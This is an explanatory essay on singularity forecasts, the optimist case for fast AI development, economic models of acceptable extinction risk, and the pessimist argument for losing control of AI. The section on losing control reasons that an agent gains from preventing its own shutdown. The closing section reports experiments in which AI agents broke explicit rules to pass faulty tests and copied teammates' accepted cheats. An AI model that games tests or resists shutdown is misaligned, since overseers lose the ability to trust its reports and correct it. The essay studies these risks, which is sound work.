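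Computing is easier to measure. Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy on 49 machines, going back to the electromechanical tabulators of the 1890 US census. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, but the trend also held for the relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors that came before them. His points curved upwards on a scale where exponential growth makes a straight line. Capacity per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, and thought three-dimensional circuits would carry on the trend.

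The mathematical model in the essay has two versions. In the simpler one, computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. The result is ordinary exponential growth. In the fuller version, spending on computing also grows exponentially, and this multiplies the rate at which knowledge accumulates. The growth rate then rises exponentially, which Kurzweil called a double exponential. He made a slip when he wrote out the solution, because his expression (*a*^(*bt*))^(*ct*) simplifies to *a*^(*bct*²), in which the exponent grows only with the square of time. His assumptions do imply a double exponential, though, and so does the formula he fitted to the data:

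calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 8 months |

Unlike Solomonoff's equation, this formula never reaches infinity, as Kurzweil acknowledged. He used "singularity" to mean the period when growth looks vertical to people who have not enhanced their brains.

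### From dollars to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. The result, 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, is about 200 times Moravec's figure, because Kurzweil counted the calculations in every connection, while Moravec estimated how many an efficient program would need to produce the same results. Under Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one brain in late 2023 and of ten billion brains in 2049.

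Kurzweil's date of 2029 depended on brain scanning as well as hardware. He thought that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, and that scanning would reveal how the brain works and lead to software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test, by being indistinguishable from a person in conversation, in 2029. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* mentions his $20,000 bet on this date with the software pioneer Mitchell Kapor, and the objection of neuroscientists and AI researchers that nobody had more than a faint idea how to do it.

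The later date comes from a calculation in the 2005 book, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second.
2. The world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, a billion times $1,000. One year's new hardware will therefore provide at least 10^26 calculations per second.
3. All living human brains together also perform about 10^26.
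4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26. One year's spending will then buy 10^35, a billion times as much as all human brains.

In The Kurzweil Library's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, Kurzweil said that people will by then multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the intelligence they have created.

The calculation depends heavily on doubling times continuing to shrink. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes 30 doublings, so fitting them into about 13 years requires one every five months. The upper end of Kurzweil's range for early-2030s hardware is a thousand times higher than 10^17. Starting there leaves 20 doublings of eight months each, which matches his 2001 formula. If capacity per dollar kept doubling once a year, the pace he reported in 2005, step 4 would arrive between the early 2050s and the early 2060s.

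AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, found no reason for Kurzweil's factor of a billion. If the machines built each year in the early 2030s matched the intelligence of all humanity, they would surely be disruptive already, so 2045 makes more sense as an upper limit than as a predicted date. The group also noted that Kurzweil never compared progress in software with progress in hardware, though his forecast depends on both arriving together.

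### The critics and their targets

Kurzweil's most famous chart, "Countdown to Singularity", which is separate from the computing data, plots how long ago each milestone in evolution and technology happened against the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. The points lie near a straight line, from the two billion years between the origin of life and cells to the fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

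The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil's choice of milestones follows the branch that leads to humans, through primates and hominids, and that one could draw a similar line of ever finer divisions for the ancestors of cows. Kurzweil had already defended his choice in the book by combining fifteen lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and finding the same trend. His 2010 reply to Myers, quoted in Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers*, was about a separate dispute over reverse-engineering the brain.

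The fifteen lists are weaker evidence than they look. Modis, who had collected most of them, explained that one was his own guesswork, that he had supplied the dates for another, and that only Sagan's covered the whole period with dates. The fifteenth was an average of thirteen of the others. Better lists would not solve a second problem, which is that people remember recent history in more detail. Someone who picks events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago will find gaps of 500, 250 and 125 years, which plot as a perfectly straight line whether or not anything sped up. The lists' agreement is no evidence against this bias if all the list-makers share it.

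In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, September 2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present and found that the singularity should have been imminent, not 40 years away. Kurzweil replied by email that it is not valid to extend a plot with two logarithmic axes, and that a trend needs a linear time axis. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly took Drum's point further, arguing that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and it would have shown a singularity then.

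Both had a point. When each gap between events is about half the time remaining until some date, the growth is hyperbolic and reaches infinity at that date. But the date is simply the one from which the chart-maker counts backwards. Counting from 2045 instead of 2005 visibly shifts only the last few points, because 40 years makes little difference to an event 100,000 years old. By ruling out the extension, Kurzweil therefore gave up the chart as evidence for any particular date. Kelly went too far, however, when he concluded that the singularity is a mirage that always moves with the observer. His argument works against a date read off an exponential curve or a chart of this kind, but the arrival of machines that can do the research themselves would be a definite event, whatever the graphs looked like.

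Kurzweil also wrote that humanity was reaching the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes explosive. Modis drew one exponential four times on different vertical scales and showed that the apparent knee moved from year 70 to year 7. An exponential has no knee, and Kurzweil's definition, the stage at which the trend becomes noticeable, depends on the observer. Modis then weakened his case by basing his own forecast on the knee. He estimated by eye where it lay in the growth of population, oil production and computer chips, found it at 3% to 28% of the eventual ceiling, and concluded that computing would grow less than a hundredfold after 2045.

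His main objection was that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever. Real growth follows an S-curve that starts out like an exponential and then flattens at a ceiling. Kurzweil had answered this in 2001. He agreed that each technology follows an S-curve, but held that a new technology takes over whenever an old one runs out, as had already happened four times in computing. The early data cannot settle the matter, because an S-curve at 1% of its ceiling lies only 1% below the exponential it resembles. Four successful handovers are some evidence that a fifth will succeed, but they are no law of nature. Neither is Modis's assertion that all growth has a single S-curve behind it. (He admitted that he had stopped reading the book around page 150.)

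Modis at least made a rival forecast. His later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, points out that an exponential trend implied major milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. His S-curve puts the next one around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances that includes AI. But this test has the same weakness as the original chart, because someone has to decide what counts as a milestone.

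Kurzweil quoted the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's suggestion that human brains may be too weak to understand themselves, as a giraffe's brain is, and answered that researchers had already modelled parts of the brain. In a 2007 interview with *American Scientist*, Hofstadter described the books of Kurzweil and Moravec as a mixture of solid and crazy ideas that are very hard to separate. By 2023 he had come round to something like Kurzweil's timetable. He said in a podcast interview that he had thought machines that rival people were very far off, but that systems such as GPT-4 had shaken some of his deepest beliefs, and that AI might soon leave humanity far behind. Unlike Kurzweil, he found this prospect frightening and depressing.

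### One movement becomes two

In the 1990s, people who took the singularity seriously often met on the mailing list of the Extropians, technology enthusiasts who hoped to overcome ageing, scarcity and other human limits. Kurzweil's essay reached the list within weeks. It opens by promising readers $40 trillion for understanding it. One member remarked that he had not found the money in his pockets, and Molloy (2001) posted the text under that remark in *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*.

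Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the youngest and most impatient members of this circle. In *Staring into the Singularity*, which he wrote in 1996 as a teenager, he supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work. Once AI did the work, each doubling would take half as long as the last, so growth would be hyperbolic and speed would reach infinity after four years. He wanted this to happen as soon as possible, because disease, poverty and death would go on until it did. In other early writings he argued that if life has a real purpose, a superintelligence would be the best judge of it, so people should hurry to build one even without knowing what that purpose is.

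In 2000 he helped to found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with the aim of building such a machine. While working on the design he began to doubt that intelligence would bring good values with it. *Creating Friendly AI*, from 2001, treats the machine's goals as something its designers have to get right. By his own later account, he still saw this partly as a precaution, and concluded only over the next few years that a superintelligence would probably be fatal if its designers had not solved the problem. He was no less confident that an intelligence explosion was possible, but the speed that had made him want to hurry now meant there might be no chance to correct a mistake.

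Others had seen the danger and remained optimists. Vinge admitted to "rampant technological optimism" but wrote in the same sentence that he would feel more comfortable watching the Singularity from a thousand years away. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy called for people to give up the most dangerous research. Kurzweil often appeared with him on panels as the optimist to Joy's pessimist, but usually ended up defending Joy against scientists who thought the technology was a century away.

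Kurzweil gave the dangers a chapter of his 2005 book, but he expected people to merge with their machines rather than face superintelligence as a rival. He wrote that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". Moravec saw robots as humanity's children, who would share its goals even as they took its place. Yudkowsky had come to think of the first superintelligence as a separate mind, whose goals would be whatever its designers had actually built into it.

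## The techno-optimist argument for building AI fast

People who welcomed the singularity found a much larger audience after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Their best-known texts come from investors and AI executives, who stand to gain if others take their advice. The argument these texts share has four premises:

1. New knowledge is the main cause of rising welfare.
2. AI can multiply the supply of the intelligence that produces knowledge.
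3. The gains spread to nearly everyone.
4. Delay costs lives, because people go on dying of things that faster progress would have prevented.

The conclusion is that people should build AI as fast as they can. This also requires that hurrying not add dangers large enough to outweigh the gains. Optimists often leave out this fifth premise, and their disagreements with one another are mostly about it.

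### Knowledge and intelligence

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, argued for the first premise by elimination. He claimed that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since rich countries are depopulating and resources are limited, he concluded that growth must come from technology. He added that "everything good is downstream of growth", but this does not follow from his argument. The premise is easier to defend if it is about knowledge itself rather than growth, since vaccination ended smallpox at a cost that hardly shows up in economic output.

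Clark gave the IMF a reason to think that intelligence is the scarce input. He said that for half a century most countries have employed more and more researchers while research productivity has fallen, apparently because new ideas are getting harder to find. If so, progress would slow unless something other than people did part of the research. Altman wrote that the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different" if AI could do a decade's research in a year or a month. He and Andreessen both treat intelligence and energy as the inputs that limit everything else. Andreessen wanted to drive both "to infinity", and he called for deliberate acceleration to make sure that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns comes true, which implies that the acceleration is not inevitable.

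### Amodei's returns to intelligence

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei examined the second premise more carefully. He imagined millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asked how much it would speed things up.

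In economics, the marginal return on an input is the extra output from adding a little more of it while everything else stays fixed. For example, an air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposed treating intelligence as an input of this kind and asking, for each task, how much being smarter would help and how soon.

Amodei conceded five bottlenecks. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, which has too few accelerator results to choose between its many theories. Chaotic systems stay unpredictable however intelligent the forecaster is. Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials slow progress, and the laws of physics set absolute limits. Over time, intelligence can get around some of these obstacles, for example by finding ways to replace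 animal experiments with cell cultures. He therefore rejected both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

Amodei estimated that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, many do not depend on one another, and some came much later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. He concluded that talent is the main constraint, and guessed that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. Biology would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He was very sceptical that it could make 100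 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

This is weak evidence for a tenfold speed-up. People who make several discoveries may owe them partly to well-funded laboratories. CRISPR came late partly because biologists lacked data, which is one of the bottlenecks Amodei himself lists. They recognised only in 2005 that it stores fragments of virus DNA, once their databases held enough virus sequences to match. His boldest forecast, a human lifespan of 150 years, extends the twentieth-century rise in life expectancy from about 40 to 75. As he acknowledged, that rise came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, while a drug against ageing would have to work quite differently and might take decades to test.

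### Who would get the gains

To support the third premise, Andreessen cited an estimate by Nordhaus that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create. The other 98% goes to everyone else, largely through better and cheaper products. But the estimate is an average over past technologies, and it does not show which other people benefit.

Andreessen also argued from comparative advantage that machines cannot cause lasting unemployment, since even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. This guarantees that people will have something useful to do, but not that they can live on the pay. If a machine can do a job for a dollar an hour, no employer needs to pay a person more than that. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) expect people to lose this competition eventually. Altman also expects "whole classes of jobs" to disappear,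 but he thinks the world will become rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before. The third premise therefore depends on what governments do.

Amodei was less confident about poverty than about medicine. Output per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and he did not expect intelligence alone to overcome corruption and weak institutions. He guessed that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. In what he called a dream scenario, developing economies would grow by 20% a year, and sub-Saharan Africa would reach China's current output per person in 5 to 10 years. At that rate it would take the full ten years, with output per person rising from $2,000 to about $12,400.

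### Benefits so far

Microsoft published a study in *Science* on 22 October 2026 that supports the optimists on medicine. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes how its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before they made a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

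These differences are large, but nobody was treated in the study. A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if a treatment exists and the patient gets it in time. Real patients also forget or leave out details, and a hospital generalist with a very hard case can call a specialist. The study is good evidence that expert diagnosis could become cheap and widely available. To find out whether the system would reduce deaths, researchers would need to introduce it in randomly chosen clinics and compare their patients' outcomes with those at other clinics.

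In mathematics, Clark pointed to AI solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, and to the Jacobian conjecture, about when polynomial formulas can be reversed. AI has also solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Clark said the AI supplied core insights in many such cases. These results strongly support the second premise because they are new knowledge that people had failed to find for decades.

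They are much weaker evidence about welfare. Engineers were already using the Navier–Stokes equations to design aircraft, and settling the mathematical question does not by itself improve an aeroplane. Mathematics also has few of Amodei's bottlenecks, because there are no cells to grow or patients to recruit, and a computer can check a proof. Rapid progress there may therefore be a poor guide to the pace of progress in medicine. Clark also mentioned drugs largely designed by AI that are now in trials, which will provide better evidence about welfare than any theorem.

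### With brakes or without

Andreessen opposes holding technology back. He listed "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the names of a campaign against technology, and he counts as an enemy the precautionary principle, which calls for holding back a technology until there is good reason to think it safe. The first two names on his list of "patron saints" are pseudonymous accounts from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement whose followers want technology to develop as fast as possible and oppose most regulation of AI. The list also includes von Neumann, who warned that what makes technologies useful also makes them dangerous.

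Andreessen described his techno-optimism as a material philosophy, not a political one, and denied being a utopian. In *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) disputed both claims. The claim that his philosophy isn't political is hard to accept, since he names central planning and bureaucracy as enemies.

Other optimists attach conditions. Altman wrote in 2025 that the best path might be to solve the alignment problem first, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Clark said that people can share in the benefits if they show foresight and restraint, and noted that better AI programming had already helped both hackers and defenders. Amodei explained that he concentrates on the risks because market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, while deliberate effort can do much more to change the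 risks. He followed his optimistic essay with *The Adolescence of Technology*, which discusses the dangers and uses the same definition of powerful AI.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed another kind of condition in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants people to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software, and to be much more careful with superintelligence. He calls this d/acc, where the "d" stands for "defensive", among other things.

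Amodei's condition matters only if people are prepared to stop when it is not met. He also wants a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in AI by "scaling quickly" and keeping chips from their adversaries. That makes stopping harder, because a country trying to keep a lead has a strong reason not to wait for safety research. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom counts Amodei among the accelerationists, along with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and calls that position "abhorrent" under present circumstances.

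### What a year of delay costs

Andreessen called it "a form of murder" when people die because AI that could have saved them was held back. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) put the number of deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If advanced AI could prevent half of these deaths, a year's delay would mean 31 million more deaths. The number would be lower if the cures had to wait for clinical trials or factories and would arrive at much the same time anyway.

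The same calculation has to include deaths from moving too fast. With about eight billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. In this example, a year's delay would prevent more deaths than it causes if it lowered the risk by more than 0.4 percentage points. If AI could prevent every death, the delay would have to lower the risk by about 0.8 points. Andreessen counted only the deaths from delay, so his argument works only if an extra year would make almost no difference to safety.

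### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and society chooses how long to use it.

Jones started from the value Americans place on staying alive. Estimates put a year of life at around $250,000, about six times the average person's annual consumption of $40,000. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as this multiple is below 10, the ratio of the 10% gain to the 1% risk. The multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar means less to them, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

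How soon the multiple reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. The multiple then reaches 10 only after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and society has accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the coefficient is 2, each doubling adds half as much welfare as the one before, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% total risk of extinction.

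The size of the risk matters just as much. If the annual risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, which is below today's multiple of 6, so nobody should use the AI at all. Jones called both risk figures "completely made up" and used them only to show how the trade-off works.

In his second model, society faces a single gamble when it adopts AI. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
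|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite consumption justifies little risk in the lower two rows. With a coefficient of 2, welfare today is 6 units on Jones's scale and can never exceed 7, no matter how rich people become. Ordinary growth would provide part of that last unit even without AI.

Longer lives change the result much more than greater wealth does. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people who are already well off value extra years far more than extra goods. The strongest economic case for taking risks with AI therefore depends on medicine, especially on slowing ageing, where Amodei's evidence is weakest.

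Giving future people more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. Jones considered a case in which AI brings infinite consumption and risk aversion is 2. If AI did not lengthen lives, the extra weight lowered the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more that mattered. If AI halved the death rate, the extra weight raised the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. With a fixed birth rate, longer lives mean more people are alive in every later period, and Jones counted all of them as a benefit. Someone who does not think a larger population makes the world better would reject the 91% figure. Jones also treated a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and noted that many people would disagree.

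### Growiec and Prettner's much lower limits

Growiec and Prettner compared growth of 1.75% a year without an AI takeover with much faster growth after one. They think the fastest growth requires people to hand over the most important decisions, because human managers and officials would slow everything down, so in their framework people cannot get the full benefit without running the risk.

In one of their main cases, the economy grows by 30% a year after the takeover, and future welfare counts for 3% less with each year that passes. If risk aversion is 1, it is worth accepting a 45% chance of immediate extinction. If it is 1.5, the limit falls to 0.28%. (The paper's text gives 0.0028%, apparently because the authors read the 0.0028 in their table as a percentage.)

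This limit is far below any of Jones's, even though 1.5 is a lower level of risk aversion than his 2, because Growiec and Prettner make a different assumption about how good life is now. They set welfare to zero at bare subsistence, and their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that level. With risk aversion of 1.5, people already enjoy more than 99% of the greatest possible welfare, so growth can add almost nothing. A year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with the six that Jones took from American data. Using Jones's figure in the same calculation raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Risk aversion still matters enormously after this change, but the 0.28% limit depends on the much higher value of life.

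They also asked how long after the takeover a guaranteed extinction would have to come to be worth accepting. In the same case, the answer is 42 years if risk aversion is 1 and 196 years if it is 1.5. These figures depend on heavily discounting the welfare of future people. At 3% a year, the welfare of someone living 196 years from now counts for less than a three-hundredth of that of someone alive today. Without discounting, no delay would be long enough, because a future without extinction would be infinitely valuable.

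### Bostrom's patient

Bostrom compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide on a dangerous operation. Without superintelligence, he assumed, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it now raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40,

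which holds for any risk below 97%.

This result is very sensitive to its assumptions. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. If people discount future years of life by 3% a year, and face a constant risk of death that leaves them an average of 40 more years to live, the limit for the 1,400-year case falls from 97% to about 44%. The calculation also assumes that the only alternative is never building superintelligence.

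Bostrom therefore asked how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Under many assumptions, his answer was a few years at most. He favoured moving quickly until people could build superintelligence, then pausing briefly before using it fully. He also warned that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

A simplified model shows that averaging deaths over a lifetime overstates the risk of dying during a short delay. Suppose people want the best chance of both living until the launch and surviving it. If *m* is the yearly risk of dying from ordinary causes and *s* is the rate at which research reduces the extinction risk, they should wait until that risk has fallen to *m*/(*m* + *s*). Let the risk start at 20% and fall by about 10% of its current level each year. If people have an average of 40 years left and a constant death rate, that rate is 2.5% a year and the threshold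 is 20%, so they should launch at once. But the actual death rate today is only about 0.8%, because most people are not yet old. That lowers the threshold to about 7% and makes it worth waiting nearly ten years, or slightly less because people age while they wait.

Bostrom considered only people who are alive now. If future generations count too, extinction would also prevent all their lives, while a delay would only postpone the benefits. He had argued in 2003 that, from that point of view, even very long delays could be best if they reduced the risk of extinction. The surgery comparison also leaves out consent, since a patient decides about their own operation, but a few companies or governments could launch superintelligence on behalf of everyone.

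### Altman asks for limits

In late 2026, Altman began to argue for limits that would apply to every laboratory. At the end of November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. A week later, Altman appeared on a podcast run by Andreessen's firm, with its other founder, Ben Horowitz. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reports that Altman asked for "common limits" on how fast AI can improve itself. Altman, who describes himself as an accelerationist, said he had come to this view with regret and was not highly confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people.

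Altman remained as optimistic as before about what AI could do. In the same interview he said that the next generation of models might invent new chips, or even space elevators and nanobots. But he now doubted the fifth premise, that going faster adds no danger large enough to outweigh the gains. In Jones's first model, raising the annual risk from 1% to 2% reduces the period of rapid AI progress from 40 years to zero.

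Altman asked for common limits because a laboratory that slows down alone may fall behind. Common limits would also make it harder to overtake whichever laboratory is ahead when the limits take effect, so smaller competitors have reason to be suspicious when a leading company proposes them.

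## The techno-pessimist argument that advanced AI will end badly

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took Kurzweil's forecasts seriously and wrote one of the most influential early warnings. He met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998 and got a partial draft of his next book, which promised people near-immortality through merging with robots. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalled that reading the draft made him more uneasy, because he felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the danger. Joy quoted Kurzweil's own estimate, which was only "a better than even chance of making it through".

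Joy was most troubled by a passage that Kurzweil had quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician and terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski considered two futures. In one, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until society is so complicated that turning them off would amount to suicide. People come to depend on the machines without deliberately handing over power or having it seized from them. In the other, a tiny elite controls the machines and no longer needs anyone else's work. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. He also worried that new technologies would soon let small groups cause mass destruction.

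Today's pessimists expect disaster to come in one of three ways. AI systems could pursue goals of their own and overpower or kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People could gradually lose influence over their own institutions, even if AI systems never revolt. Or terrorists or would-be dictators could use AI that does exactly what they want. Joy's essay covers gradual dependence and misuse at length, but has much less on why a machine would turn against the people who made it.

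### Four steps to losing control

The argument that it would do so has four steps:

1. A machine can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal.
2. Most goals give it a reason to gain resources and to stop people from shutting it down.
3. Training rewards behaviour that scores well, so the machine may end up with a different goal from the one its developers intended.
4. If the transition to superintelligence is fast, people will have little time to find and correct the mistake.

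Growiec and Prettner point out that none of this requires a conscious or hostile machine. A conflict over something that people and the machine both need, such as energy, is enough. The argument, in Good's terms, is that people should not expect a machine to be docile by default.

Step 1 is hard to deny as a claim about what is possible. If a programmer reversed the sign of a chess program's score, the program would try to lose with exactly the same skill. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said of AI in general that being intelligent and wanting what people want are "two very different things", according to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*. But developers train their systems on human writing and then train them further to be helpful, so they don't pick a goal at random from all the possible ones. Step 1 rules out only the hope that good values come with intelligence automatically, which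 Yudkowsky held as a young man. By the same reasoning, intelligence need not bring a desire for power. The psychologist Steven Pinker asks the pessimists whether it does, according to Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*.

The argument therefore needs step 2, which says that power is useful to a machine even if power isn't one of its goals. Growiec and Prettner list four things that help with any open-ended goal: staying in existence with the goal intact, acquiring resources, becoming more efficient, and learning more. Suppose an AI agent whose only goal is to finish a task estimates a 5% chance that someone will switch it off first. Preventing the shutdown would raise its chance of success from 95% to 100%.

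The best reply is that a reason is not always decisive. If training has also given the agent a strong aversion to resisting people, five percentage points won't outweigh it. The qualification "open-ended" also matters, because an agent that has to book a flight by Friday gains nothing from controlling the world's energy supply. However, companies want agents that work on broad goals for months, and resources and survival are most useful for those goals.

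The difficulty in step 3 is that nobody writes a goal into a modern AI system by hand. Developers adjust the system until its behaviour scores well. For chatbots, the score often comes from people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A system that has learned to please the raters behaves just like one that has learned to help people, except where the raters make mistakes. The score may be a poor substitute for what people want, which researchers call a failure of outer alignment. Even if the score matches what people want, the system may learn some other goal that happened to score well in training, which is called a failure of inner alignment.

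Optimists can answer that developers find bad scores and fix them, and that a system trained on human writing usually understands what people mean. Pessimists will say that a system can understand a wish without sharing it. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback and now heads the Alignment Research Center, takes a position in between. In an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he says he expects better scoring to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no current approach on its own has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out the rest. This is circular in the same way as Good's proviso, since people would need to trust the machine that gave them the answer.

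As for step 4, engineers usually learn from failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this won't work here because alignment has to succeed on the first critical try. After a takeover, nobody could try again. The obvious reply is that there will be many earlier tries, and if each generation of AI is only a little more capable than the last, its faults will show while developers can still switch it off. The strength of this reply depends largely on how fast AI can improve itself. Even if progress is slow, a system that behaves well when it has no chance of taking over may behave differently when it does, and nobody can observe that beforehand. Developers also have to stop when they see a warning, which is hard for a company whose competitors carry on.

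The four steps support serious concern much better than they support the certainty in the book's title. Someone who accepts step 1 and gives each of the other three an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance that all four are true at 51%. Even at 95% each, there is a one-in-seven chance that at least one step is false. A doubter who gives each only 30% should still put the chance that all four are true at 2.7%. If losing control meant extinction, that would be about 216 million expected deaths.

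### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

Step 3 predicts reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the largest body of experiments on how reward hacking spreads between AI agents, with 17 experiments covering 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing each design and analysis in writing before collecting the data.

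Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to the tests and required the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. The agent could therefore do honest work and fail the test, report the problem, or break the rule and pass.

When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it. Seeing a teammate succeed by cheating had a much larger effect. Among agents who found an accepted cheat in the record, 94%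 cheated, compared with 4% of those who found only honest work.

The 94% applies to this one model, which accounted for four fifths of all the agents. A later experiment compared three OpenAI models:

| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. An earlier study by other researchers found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Claude may therefore have improved between versions, but the two studies used different setups.

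Catching the cheats helped less than one might expect. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one cheated anyway. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two. But if the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

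Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission, and many of them wrote this in their reasoning. If that is right, they were misjudging what people wanted, and nothing suggests that they had a secret aim. Alternatively, the agents may simply have learned from the record that a method worked. Either way, they followed evidence of what would be accepted over an explicit rule, which gives some support to step 3.

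The experiments give no support to step 2, since they did not test whether agents would gather resources or resist a shutdown. The habit was not very durable either. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem 70% of the time, against 32% for those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. In networks of 256 agents, one planted cheater raised cheating to 30% within a few rounds, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are a poor guide to how often cheating starts in ordinary use.

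### What present systems can show about superintelligence

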